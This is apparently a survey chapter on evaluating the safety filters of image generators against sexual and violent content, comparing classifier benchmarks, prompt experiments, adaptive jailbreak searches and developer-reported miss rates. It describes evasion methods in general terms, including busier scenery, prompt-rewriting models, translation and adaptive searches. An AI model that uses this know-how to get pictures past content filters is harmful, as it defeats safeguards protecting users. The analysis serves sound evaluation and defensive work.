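Xu and colleagues found a gap in how often classifiers miss sexual and violent pictures. They tested the classifiers on one public set of sexual pictures and another of violent ones. NudeNet's accuracy on the violent set was exactly zero, which suggests that the set contained no permitted pictures, since NudeNet would probably have classified some of those correctly. If so, the reported accuracy figures are really recall.

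| Classifier | Sexual set | Violent set |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | 95% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% |
| LlavaGuard | 92% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% |
| Azure's commercial filter | 88% | 61% |

The results are similar for sexual pictures but vary more for violent ones. LlavaGuard is the most striking example. In Google's test, a smaller version of it caught every violent picture but also flagged about 70% of the permitted ones. The tests used different versions of LlavaGuard, different instructions and different definitions of "violence". Google's policy covers only shocking or gratuitous violence. When Zeng and colleagues relabelled UnsafeBench under that policy, so few violent violations remained that they reported only false positives for that category.

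In PolicyShiftBench, whether models judge nudity or violence more accurately depends on which half of the benchmark is used. On one half, GPT-5.4 was right in 51% of the nudity cases and 78% of those in a category that combines violence with hate, terrorism and self-harm. On the other half, it was right in 94% and 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same reversal. Differences in the share of pictures that should be flagged probably explain much of it. On the second half, a small model that correctly flagged almost nothing was still right in 97% of the nudity cases, so nearly all of those pictures must have been permitted, and a model could do well on them by not flagging nudity.

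Tests on fixed sets show that current classifiers can recognise most pictures that are conspicuously sexual. The three commercial services caught between 91% and 98% of the pornography before any changes. Results for violence depend much more on whose definition the testers use. These tests don't establish that a filter in a product would miss more violence than sexual content, which depends on the policy, the threshold and the pictures that reach the filter.

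Fixed sets may also overstate a filter's recall, because the earlier layers of a product should already have stopped many of the obvious violations. A set like UnsafeBench probably overstates false positive rates too, because most pictures that people make are nothing like the results of a search for sexual or violent keywords.

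## Experiments that vary the prompt

In a prompt experiment, researchers change a request in a controlled way, generate pictures from it and check how the filters handle them. This shows what happens when a user rewords a request. Testing a classifier on a fixed set of pictures can show how well it recognises forbidden content, but not the effect of rewording.

### Changing the harmless parts of a scene

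Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 36,000 violating images generated from prompts that varied the harmless things around the forbidden content. They call it a "context shift" when such a change makes a classifier miss an image it would otherwise catch. For example, most classifiers easily block a lone nude figure in an empty scene but may miss one in a busier scene.

Individual classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images, so the same variety of scenery can be a much bigger problem for one filter than for another. The set contains only violating images, so it can't be used to measure false positive rates.

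For the older filters built on CLIP, it's fairly easy to see why scenery could matter, because they compare a single embedding of the whole picture with a forbidden concept. Suppose the embedding is the sum of two parts, one of length f that points toward the forbidden concept and one of length s, at right angles to it, that represents the scenery. The cosine similarity with the concept is then

f / √(f² + s²)

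If the forbidden and scenery parts of the embedding are equally long, the similarity is 0.71. If the scenery part is twice as long, the similarity falls to 0.45, even though the forbidden part hasn't changed. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would block the first picture and pass the second. Real embeddings are less tidy, and multimodal models such as GPT-4o don't make a single such comparison, so they must miss pictures for other reasons. A body-part detector like NudeNet should be less affected by scenery unless the body part becomes small or hidden.

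The 4.1% to 36% range is for nude and sexual content and shouldn't be applied to violence. A similar experiment on violence would be harder to design, because whether a violent picture breaks the rules often depends partly on its setting. Adding a film crew to a picture of a wounded soldier, for example, may make a prohibited image permissible. A change in the classifier's output would then be correct, so the researchers would need new human labels for every setting.

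Xie and colleagues also used the missed images to train a language model that rewrites prompts. On requests it hadn't seen, the rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. This is good evidence that the failures are systematic, since unrelated accidents would have given the model nothing to learn. The failures carried over to commercial products, including the image generators DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3.

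### What a bypass rate is made of

Three things have to happen before a violating image reaches a user. The request has to pass the prompt filter, the generator has to draw something forbidden, and the output filter has to miss it. Let A be the share of requests that pass the prompt filter, G the share of those that yield a violating image, and M the output filter's miss rate on these images. If each request produces one image, then

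bypass rate = A × G × M

The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen when someone changes a request.

| Version of the request | A | G | M | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 90% | 4% | 0.18% |
| Vaguer wording | 80% | 30% | 4% | 0.96% |
| Direct, with a busier scene | 5% | 90% | 36% | 1.62% |

An outside tester would see the bypass rate rise with both the vaguer wording and the busier scene. The vaguer wording got more requests past the prompt filter, while the busier scene raised the output filter's miss rate. Neither change affected the other filter's rate. The vaguer wording also made the generator less likely to draw anything forbidden, so the bypass rate rose much less than the share of requests that passed the prompt filter.

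*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, counts an attack as successful only if the picture also matches the original forbidden request. This is sensible because a heavily disguised request may get past the filter but produce an unrelated picture. Counting that picture as a success would overstate how often the filter fails.

Xie and colleagues ran classifiers on finished pictures, so the range they found measures M. Many other prompt experiments mostly measure A or G, even when their titles mention safety in general.

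### Choosing the prompts

Few of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a widely used test set, ask for sexual or violent pictures, which limits its use as a test. A generator could deliver few such pictures on I2P for that reason alone. Jin and colleagues had people relabel the prompts, and 36.3% came out as safe or irrelevant. The share in the sexual category fell from 17.7% to 2.6% (122 prompts), and the share in the category for physical harm and violence fell from 14.1% to 2.4% (114 prompts).

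But a prompt's text doesn't determine what a generator will draw, as the photo-restoration prompt showed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore chose the prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* based on the pictures that resulted. They collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o make the wording clearer, and removed near-duplicates. They ran the rest through two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and checked by hand whether the pictures contained the intended content. The 6,432 prompts that passed cover six categories and 14 subcategories. In their comparison, 74% of the pictures made from these prompts were risky, against 32% for I2P.

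This screening gives the classifiers many risky pictures to catch, but it also biases the comparison between generators, because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. They report that more capable generators tend to produce more risky pictures, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average of the eight they tested. The selection probably doesn't fully explain this trend, because HiDream, a capable generator not used in the screening, came second.

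In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 prompts from a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-seeming requests that produce unsafe pictures. A quarter were meant to elicit sexual content and a quarter violence, and the rest concerned hate and bias. Four language models then wrote variations, for example by changing the place or making the wording vaguer, until there were 27,650 prompts. The number of distinct places mentioned rose from 58 to 535.

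The new prompts add real variety and worked about as often as the originals. But each original has up to 28 variants, which tend to succeed or fail together, so the 27,650 prompts provide much less evidence than that many independent trials would. The originals were also already successful attacks, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

A fourth set starts from captions of news photographs. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had a language model turn the captions into harmful requests in five categories, including sexual content and gore. Each harmful prompt therefore has a harmless counterpart about the same event. By comparing the two, the researchers found that generators mostly draw harmful scenes as competently as ordinary ones. They also used text classifiers to confirm that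 the harmful prompts were harmful, so a prompt filter in a real product would probably have stopped many of them.

### What generators draw without filters

Several of these experiments test open generators without external filters, so they measure G. They are still useful because G determines how much an output filter has to catch. Zhang and colleagues made two pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if either was risky. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts for five of their eight generators.

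| Generator | Explicit sexual content | Borderline sexual content | Weapons and conflict | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 67.6 |
| PixArt | 20.8 | 59.5 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| FLUX | 95.5 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 86.3 |
| HiDream | 78.1 | 88.4 | 97.1 | 94.6 |

PixArt stood out because it produced explicit sexual pictures for only about a fifth of the prompts that asked for them, but bloody pictures for nine-tenths of the prompts that asked for those. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers tend to work on preventing pornography and neglect other risks. This conclusion fits PixArt well and some of the other generators loosely. Five of the eight generators had a lower rate for explicit sexual content than for either kind of violence.

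Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a wider gap between gore and sexual prompts. People rated 1,500 images from five open generators and judged 89.2% of those made from gore prompts harmful, compared with 47.6% of those made from sexual prompts. Sexual prompts were especially likely to produce harmful images on versions that hobbyists had trained further on explicit material, while standard versions readily produced violent images without this extra training.

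If a company uses a generator like these, its output filter may therefore receive more violent than sexual pictures from the same number of forbidden requests, which is unfortunate because classifiers agree less about violence. But both studies define violence more broadly than some companies do. Zhang and colleagues include a subcategory for weapons and conflict, so the war-film poster might count as risky even with no blood in it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues asked separately about realism, which matters for a rule like OpenAI's against photorealistic gore. FLUX.1-dev, one of the more capable generators, produced pictures that were both harmful and clearly realistic in 30.9% of cases.

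Giakoumoglou and colleagues also ran automatic image classifiers on the pictures that people had rated. Most of what the classifiers flagged was harmful, but they missed many harmful pictures (high precision, low recall). Because people labelled the pictures, this is more convincing evidence about M than results from a set labelled by another model.

Quaye and colleagues used classifiers to judge their 138,000 images, and the resulting figures are hard to interpret. On average, NudeNet flagged 31% of images as unsafe, Stable Diffusion's filter 36% and Q16 12%. NudeNet detects nudity, yet only a quarter of the original prompts were meant to produce sexual pictures. Either many of the other prompts also led to nudity or NudeNet was flagging harmless pictures. All five generators, of which DALL·E 2 is the best known, were already old in 2025, so the percentages are poor estimates for current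 products.

### What prompt filters catch

Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters without generating images, using 15,750 prompts labeled by humans. Of these, 10,000 were harmless requests from real users, 3,750 asked for forbidden content, and 2,000 came from earlier research on disguising such requests. The benchmark scores image classifiers separately, so a weakness in either type of filter shows up in its own score.

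| Prompt filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Azure's text filter | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google's text filter | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, given examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |

The word list did worst, as one would expect, because a request for a forbidden picture need not contain any word on the list. GPT-4o had the highest recall, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless requests, which would make an image generator almost unusable.

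OpenAI's moderation service looks mediocre in the table mainly because it blocked only prompts with very high scores. If we pick one forbidden and one harmless prompt at random, it scores the forbidden one higher 93% of the time, the best result of any filter in the test. A lower threshold would have caught many more forbidden requests but also raised more false alarms. In an extreme case of the same problem, Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing, although its scores separated the two kinds of prompt somewhat better than chance.

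These figures don't measure recall for sexual and violent requests alone. Of the 3,750 ordinary forbidden prompts, 521 were sexual and 382 were about physical harm. Others asked for copyrighted characters or political disinformation, which many text filters aren't meant to catch, so a filter could catch every sexual prompt and still have low recall on the full set.

### English and Dutch

Language is a useful thing to vary because translating a prompt changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tried this with English and Dutch on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Those models are old, so the results are out of date, but they illustrate a mistake that is still easy to make.

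Pladet wrote 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts in each language. The table shows the share of the sexual ones that each system blocked.

| System | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 95% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 58% | 11% |

The one-point difference for DALL·E 3 is about five prompts in 500 and could easily be chance. Language might also hardly matter there because DALL·E 3 first translated other languages into English, then rewrote every prompt with more detail. Any filter after the translation therefore received English in both cases. The experiment shows that the whole system blocked Dutch and English prompts almost equally often, but not that its filters worked as well on Dutch as on English.

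The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion checks the finished picture, not the prompt. If Pladet used that filter, the prompt's language can have affected blocking only by changing what the generator drew. The most likely explanation for the lower blocking rate with Dutch prompts is that the generator handled Dutch poorly and often drew something harmless, which the filter correctly let through. Pladet concludes that, in most of the comparisons, a lower blocking rate did not mean more unsafe pictures.

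The same thing happened when Pladet added harmless detail to the prompts that a system had blocked. Stable Diffusion's filter still blocked 75% of the 288 English prompts and 37% of the 57 Dutch ones, which Pladet calls a weak spot. But by Pladet's grading, 93% of the 72 English pictures that Stable Diffusion then produced were safe, as were 89% of the roughly 36 Dutch ones. That leaves about five unsafe pictures in English and four in Dutch, far too few to show which language is riskier.

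Some of the 72 English prompts might have got through even without the added detail, since the generator produces a different picture each time. Rerunning the blocked prompts unchanged would have shown how many did.

For violence, Stable Diffusion blocked nothing in either language, as expected of a filter designed to detect sexual content. DALL·E 3 blocked almost half of the English violence prompts and somewhat more of the Dutch ones. Again, this difference could come from the translation and rewriting. Pladet used an automatic toxicity scorer to compare prompts before and after DALL·E 3 rewrote them, and found that rewriting often made prompts less harmful, but not the Dutch prompts about violence.

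English and Dutch are also closely related, and Dutch has plenty of online text to train on. A filter that treats prompts in these two languages alike may still do badly on prompts in Amharic or Khmer.

### Prompts that adapt to the filter

These experiments all use prompts fixed in advance, but a determined user adjusts to refusals, and software can do so thousands of times. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested several commercial products with software that learns from earlier results, so theirs is the strongest evidence here about adaptive testing. The software made three images from each prompt, and a prompt counted as successful if at least one image broke the rules. For nudity, people had to confirm the violation.

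| Product | Successful nudity prompts | Rate per image if the three were independent |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 4.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The last column comes from the earlier formula for repeated attempts, where q is the chance that an image is a confirmed violation:

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.133
q = 1 − 0.867^(1/3) ≈ 0.047

Images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. Without assuming independence, we can say only that the rate per image for DALL·E 3 was between 4.4% and 13.3%. It would be 4.4% if every successful prompt yielded exactly one violating image, and 13.3% if each yielded three.

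This matters for predicting what more attempts would achieve, because the published success rate is compatible with two different cases. If every prompt had a 4.7% chance per image, about 38% of the prompts would succeed at least once in ten images. If instead 15% of the prompts worked half the time and the rest never worked, the result for three images would be almost the same, at 13.1%, but only about 15% of the prompts would succeed at least once in ten.

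These rates depend heavily on how long the software had been learning. While it was still searching, with a budget of 2,500 image requests, 5.2% of its DALL·E 3 prompts succeeded. The rate rose to 13.3% in a later stage, when the software concentrated on what had worked best. On GPT-Image-2, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3%. These rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a violating picture, since few ordinary users use prompts that software has developed to produce one.

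A fixed list of prompts would have made both products look much safer. The team also tried 2,048 prompts released by another research project, and Gemini scored 0.8% of them as successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. It scored 24.4% of the adaptive prompts as successful on DALL·E 3 and 5.1% on GPT-Image-2. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the old prompts were developed against a much weaker generator. It does show that a product can do very well on an old list and still be vulnerable to a tester who adapts.

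For graphic violence, the success rates after adjusting for the judge's precision were 5.4% on DALL·E 3, 20.9% on Nano Banana 2 and 19.1% on GPT-Image-2. Violence seems to have got through more often than nudity on the two newer products, nearly six times as often on GPT-Image-2. This fits the evidence that generators draw violence readily and that classifiers are less consistent about it. But people agreed less about which violent pictures broke the rules, and the adjustment is rough. DALL·E 3's figure is hard to compare with the others because the team had to use a different language model to write its violence prompts.

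Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran a small experiment to isolate the output filter. They put OpenAI's moderation service around an open generator and changed only the threshold for blocking finished pictures. Two older methods had learned to get past the lenient setting, where 13.0% and 8.3% of their images counted as violations. At the strict setting, both rates fell to zero. Training the methods directly against the strict setting didn't help much, because they almost never succeeded and so had little to learn from.

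The experiment doesn't show that a strict threshold solves the problem. The team's own software still succeeded with about 3% of its prompts at the strict setting, which blocked any picture with a sexual content score above 0.05 instead of 0.85. The experiment also doesn't show how many permitted pictures that setting would block.

### Which filter a change affects

Rewording a request, translating it or adding text to it directly changes what the prompt filter checks. Jin and colleagues' results show the effect on this filter alone, because no generator or image classifier was involved. If an output filter sees only the picture, these changes affect it only when the generator draws something different, as Stable Diffusion probably did with Dutch prompts.

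Changing the setting, the surrounding objects or the artistic style affects the output filter by changing the picture. The best evidence for this comes from Xie and colleagues' images and Qu and colleagues' style experiments. Users have to request these changes in words, so the changes may also affect the prompt filter. An output filter that also reads the prompt could respond to changes in the wording or the picture.

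Testers of a hosted product see only a refusal or a picture, so they usually can't tell why a prompt failed. When 3.3% of prompts succeed on GPT-Image-2, the prompt filter might be blocking nearly everything, the generator might be avoiding nudity, or the output filter might be catching nearly all the explicit pictures.

A high bypass rate is more informative than a low one because A, G and M are each at most 1, so their product can't be larger than any of them. Xie and colleagues' rewritten prompts raised the chance of getting a violating image from DALL·E 3 to over 50%. If that is the rate for single attempts, and if the judge classified the pictures correctly, the output filter must have missed more than half of the violating images those prompts produced. For nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues got no more than 13.3% on DALL·E 3, with three images per prompt and people checking the results.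 The two teams used different prompts, and may have counted different kinds of content and tested at different times, but the gap is large enough that people should check the pictures behind the higher figure before anyone relies on it.

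## What developers report about their own filters

Unlike outside testers, developers can examine the pictures their filters blocked, so they can measure the output filter's miss rate directly. The newest image system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page covers Images 2.6, released in November 2026.

For that card, OpenAI tested both versions of the generator, Sunburst (better at detail) and Flare (faster), with 3,077 difficult prompts designed to produce violating images. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), violating images got past the filters for 1.72% of the prompts on Sunburst and 2.14% on Flare, or 53 and 66 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference from Images 2.5. It also notes that the test doesn't measure how often violating images reach actual users.

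Images 2.6 can make short animations (GIFs), which can break the rules through movement or the order of the frames even when every frame is permitted on its own. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but Arab 48 reports that the company still finds violations involving motion hard to detect.

These totals don't separate the prompt filter's results from the output filter's. OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 does, so it is a much better source on how the two filters work together.

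### The April test

In April, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images. It scored both filters on the same violating pictures, by whether each would have caught the picture or the request behind it.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
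| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The total for thinking mode is larger because OpenAI repeated the prompts to get enough violating images.

OpenAI used a model, which it calls the grader, to decide which pictures were violating. The grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as violating if the judgements reached a consensus. OpenAI doesn't define "consensus", and the definition could matter a lot for doubtful pictures. Suppose the grader flags a picture as violating 60% of the time, and its ten judgements are independent. The picture has a 63% chance of counting as a violation if six flags are enough, but a 0.6% chance if all ten are required. Even a picture that the grader flags 95% of the time would get ten flags only 60% of the time.

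A unanimous rule would therefore leave out many doubtful pictures. Filters probably miss those more often than obvious ones, so leaving them out would make recall look better than it is.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the images in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were "safe output". These figures sound much better than recall of 96.1% and 87.5%, but they describe the same misses as a share of every image in the test, including all the harmless ones:

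safe output = 1 − (share of images that are violating × miss rate)

Standard mode: 1 − 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 99.1%
Thinking mode: 1 − 0.067 × 0.125 ≈ 99.2%

With every filter switched off, standard mode would still have scored 78.0% on safe output and thinking mode 93.3%. The score is therefore a poor measure of the filters, though it is a reasonable measure of how the whole product handles these prompts.

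The two modes reach 99% in different ways. For every 1,000 images, standard mode drew 220 violating ones, and the filters missed 8.7. Thinking mode drew only 67, because OpenAI trained it to turn forbidden requests into permitted pictures, but the filters still missed 8.4. The counts are small, so thinking mode's true rate of missed images could be anywhere from about 40% lower than standard mode's to about 50% higher, but nothing here suggests that drawing fewer violating images much reduced the number that got past the filters.

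The most likely explanation is that thinking mode mainly prevents pictures that the filters would have caught anyway. When a prompt plainly asks for something forbidden, the model can detect this and draw something else. The remaining violating pictures then tend to come from prompts that look harmless, which would explain why the prompt layer's recall fell from 77% to 48%. Improving a generator can therefore lower its filters' recall, even if the filters are as good as before.

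### Whether the two layers miss the same pictures

The April figures are detailed enough to show how often one layer caught what the other missed.

| Violating images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected to be missed by both if the layers were independent | 19.8 | 55.8 |

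The last row takes a short calculation. In standard mode the image layer missed 87 of the 685 images and the prompt layer missed 156. If missing an image in one layer had no connection with missing it in the other, the expected number of joint misses would be

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) = 19.8

In thinking mode the layers missed 107 and 242 of the 464 images, which gives 55.8.

The 58 joint misses in thinking mode are almost exactly the number expected if the layers were independent. In standard mode there were about seven more than expected. If the layers were independent, an excess at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is weaker evidence against independence than a 4% chance would normally be, because related prompts tend to fail together.

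On these prompts, the prompt layer caught 69% of the images that the image layer missed in standard mode and 46% in thinking mode. Without the prompt layer, the system would have delivered 87 violating images in standard mode instead of 27.

But the two filters' misses can look nearly independent on average even if both filters miss every violating image from one family of prompts. Suppose ten of the 27 joint misses came from such a family. The other 675 images would include 17 joint misses, close to the 16.7 that independence would predict. The numbers would be the same if the ten were permitted pictures that the grader had mislabelled, in which case both filters would have been right to pass them.

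The result also depends on the mix of prompts that OpenAI chose. Mindgard's altered photo-restoration prompt named no forbidden subject, so the prompt layer had little to detect. If the prompt layer misses every request of a certain kind, the stack's miss rate for that kind is the same as the output filter's. Someone who adjusts a prompt after each refusal is also searching for requests that both layers miss, however rare they are in OpenAI's set. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate for a determined user.

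### Images 2.5 by category

The April card combines results for all kinds of forbidden content. In September, OpenAI reported results for Images 2.5 by category and compared both versions with Images 2.0. The card also gives the share of prompts for which a violating image would have reached the user.

OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used in each category, but the percentages narrow down the possibilities. For sexual content, the three shares are 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07%. The smallest number of prompts that fits these and the category's other published percentages is 193, with one, two and four failures. For violence and gore, the smallest number is 467. A set of 311 would match the shares of violating images, but no whole number of prompts out of 311 rounds to the 83.1% that OpenAI reports for safe pictures from Sunburst.

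The counts below are therefore inferences. Larger sets could also fit, and would give narrower intervals.

| Category and system | Violating images shown | Smallest matching count | Exact 95% interval | Misses among violating images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, 2.5 Sunburst | 0.52% | 1 of 193 | 0.01% to 2.9% | 1 of 173 (0.6%) |
| Sexual, 2.5 Flare | 1.04% | 2 of 193 | 0.1% to 3.7% | 2 of 165 (1.2%) |
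| Sexual, Images 2.0 | 2.07% | 4 of 193 | 0.6% to 5.2% | 4 of 173 (2.3%) |
| Violence and gore, 2.5 Sunburst | 0.64% | 3 of 467 | 0.1% to 1.9% | 3 of 79 (3.8%) |
| Violence and gore, 2.5 Flare | 1.93% | 9 of 467 | 0.9% to 3.6% | 9 of 66 (13.6%) |
| Violence and gore, Images 2.0 | 1.93% | 9 of 467 | 0.9% to 3.6% | 9 of 86 (10.5%) |

The share of prompts that led to a violating image was only slightly higher for violence than for sexual content, but the last column shows a much larger difference. Most violence prompts produced pictures that the test counted as safe, so the filters had far fewer violating images to catch, and they missed a larger proportion of them. For Flare, the miss rate was about 14% for violence and 1% for sexual content. Although the counts are small, the 95% intervals don't overlap (about 6% to 24% for violence, and 0.1% to 4% for sexual content).

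These miss rates are correct only if every request in the "blocked" column would have produced a violating image. If the prompt filter blocked some requests that would have produced harmless images, the true miss rates are higher.

Sunburst appears to be better than Images 2.0 in both categories, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in violating images shown, in these or any other categories. For sexual content, the test was too small to find one. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores prompts where both models had the same result and checks whether the rest favour one model more than coin tosses would. If the inferred counts are right, Images 2.0 failed on four sexual prompts. Even if Sunburst had failed on none, the models would have differed on only those four. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, or 12.5% of the time, well above the usual 5%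 threshold for significance.

The difference on violence prompts was not significant. If Sunburst's three failures had all been on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed, the six other prompts that Images 2.0 failed would all have favoured Sunburst, and the difference would have been significant (p = 0.03). So, again if the counts are right, Sunburst fixed most of the old failures but must have failed on at least one violence prompt that Images 2.0 had handled safely.

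The overall differences that did reach significance were that both new versions turned more of the prompts into permitted pictures, and so the stack blocked fewer requests. This is evidence of a change in the generator more than in the filters.

OpenAI grouped jailbreak attempts, the category closest to what Mindgard did, under "other" with religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and several other categories. The new models delivered violating images for 1.64% and 1.53% of the prompts in this mixed group. These figures don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the photo-restoration problem by September.

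### Why figures from different cards don't form a trend

In the April results, 27 of 3,112 Images 2.0 images in standard mode (0.87%) got past the filters. In the September results, the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. The overall September rates for the three systems match 34, 44 and 51 failures out of 3,112 prompts, so OpenAI may have reused the April prompts, though other prompt counts would also fit.

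Failures rose from 27 to 51 between OpenAI's two tests of Images 2.0, nearly doubling the reported rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The product's name stayed the same, but OpenAI may have changed its settings, the prompts, the policy or the grader. In both cards, OpenAI mentions a shift from checking pictures against a list of forbidden categories to judging the harm they could really do, which would change what counts as a violation.

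Comparisons within one card are much safer than comparisons between cards. Sunburst's figure rose from 1.09% in September to 1.72% in November, and Flare's rose from 1.41% to 2.14%. Much of this apparent worsening probably came from the test, because OpenAI compared the new versions with the old ones in November and found no significant overall difference.

OpenAI acknowledges that the grader's labels may contain errors and that its findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the model and safeguards it tested. The second limit is more serious here because, although a fixed set helps detect whether a new version has become worse on known problems, it misses kinds of prompts that nobody thought to include. A company that reuses the set can also fix the failures it contains without fixing similar ones elsewhere.

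### Google's classifier and an outside test

Google has published scores for ShieldGemma 2, an open classifier for other developers to install. Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends it as an output filter for image generators, but its scores don't show how well the filters on Google's own Nano Banana generators work.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gives Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on the T2ISafety benchmark, against 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter requests to make the pictures milder, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. Seedream either blocked a request or, when its filters failed, often produced something highly disturbing.

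The 52% for Google's product and OpenAI's 99% come from tests that used different prompts, judges and definitions of a safe picture. The gap could come mostly from those differences, so it doesn't show that Google's product is far less safe. A useful comparison would run both products on the same prompts and have the same people label the pictures.

### White Circle's follow-up

White Circle, the company behind *RISE*, tested several products with one method, its adaptive search for prompts that produce nude images. In October 2026 it reported that newer generators did worse than the models they replaced. The news site EURweb gives the figures.

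| Older model | Successful prompts | Newer model | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |

As before, a prompt succeeded if at least one of three images broke the rules on nudity. White Circle didn't establish why the newer models did worse. Changes to the generators or the filters could be responsible.

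The comparison has some weaknesses. The older models' figures are the ones Kharlapenko and colleagues had already published, so White Circle apparently didn't retest those models alongside the new ones. What the software learns on one product can help it on another, so if the follow-up started from the earlier runs' findings, the newer models faced a stronger attack. It's also a little suspicious that two unrelated companies' products got worse by almost the same factor, 2.4 for OpenAI and 2.2 for Google. This could be a coincidence, but an improvement in the software would produce the same pattern.

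It is also unclear who judged the new pictures. People confirmed the violations behind the older figures, but EURweb says only that the new figures used criteria calibrated against human reviewers. That could also describe scores from Gemini, White Circle's automatic judge. Gemini's scores for the older models, 5.1% for GPT-Image-2 and 15.8% for Nano Banana 2, were higher than the human-confirmed rates. If the new figures are Gemini's, the increases shrink to about 1.5 times for OpenAI and 1.3 times for Google.

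The success rate in *RISE* could change a good deal from one run to the next, even if the product's filters stayed the same. The final stage of each run had a budget of 1,500 images, enough for 500 prompts, but these came from only five families that had worked well earlier. A second run against the same product could find a better family or a worse one.

### How both results can be true

OpenAI and White Circle both compared Flare with Images 2.0, which developers call GPT-Image-2, and got opposite results. In OpenAI's September test, Flare delivered violating sexual images half as often as Images 2.0, while in White Circle's test, prompts succeeded more than twice as often on Flare as on Images 2.0.

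The small amount of data in OpenAI's comparison explains part of its conflict with White Circle's findings. If the inferred counts are right, Flare failed on two sexual prompts and Images 2.0, the older model, failed on four. If we treat these as separate counts, Flare's true failure rate could be anywhere from about a twentieth of Images 2.0's to three and a half times as high. That range easily includes a 2.4-fold increase, so OpenAI's result is weak evidence of improvement and can't rule out the decline that White Circle reports.

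A less important difference is that OpenAI's percentages are based on one result per prompt, while White Circle gave each prompt three attempts. If the three images were independent, White Circle's rates would be about 1.1% per image for GPT-Image-2 and 2.7% for Flare. These are similar in size to OpenAI's 2.07% and 1.04%, but the two models still rank in the opposite order.

Even with unlimited data, both results could be correct, because a fixed list and an adaptive search measure different things. Imagine 1,000 kinds of request. An old model fails 2% of the time on every one of them. A new model fails only 0.5% of the time on 990 of them but 50% of the time on the other ten. Its average failure rate is

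0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1.0%

A developer with a broad, fixed list of prompts would correctly report that failures had halved. Someone using software to search for weak points would find failure rates of about 2% everywhere on the old model and up to 50% on the new one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Flare's failures are concentrated like this. But a generator with new abilities, or a filter with new rules, could easily be better on familiar requests and worse on a few unfamiliar ones.

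The two methods gave very different results for violence in the older model. OpenAI found that 1.93% of its violence and gore prompts produced a violating image in Images 2.0, while Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated a success rate of 19.1% for graphic violence on GPT-Image-2. Three attempts per prompt explain some of the gap, and the two judges may have applied different standards, since OpenAI permits a lot of fictional violence. But more than 80% of OpenAI's violence prompts produced pictures that counted as safe, so its list did little to test the output filter. White Circle's software, by contrast, kept only the prompts that produced violations.

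White Circle also accessed the generators through OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces. OpenAI says its own test covered the end-to-end safety system. Developers who use the generator directly may not have the protection of ChatGPT's chat model. If this difference in access has a large effect, OpenAI's figures would better describe ChatGPT, while White Circle's would better describe apps built on the same generator.

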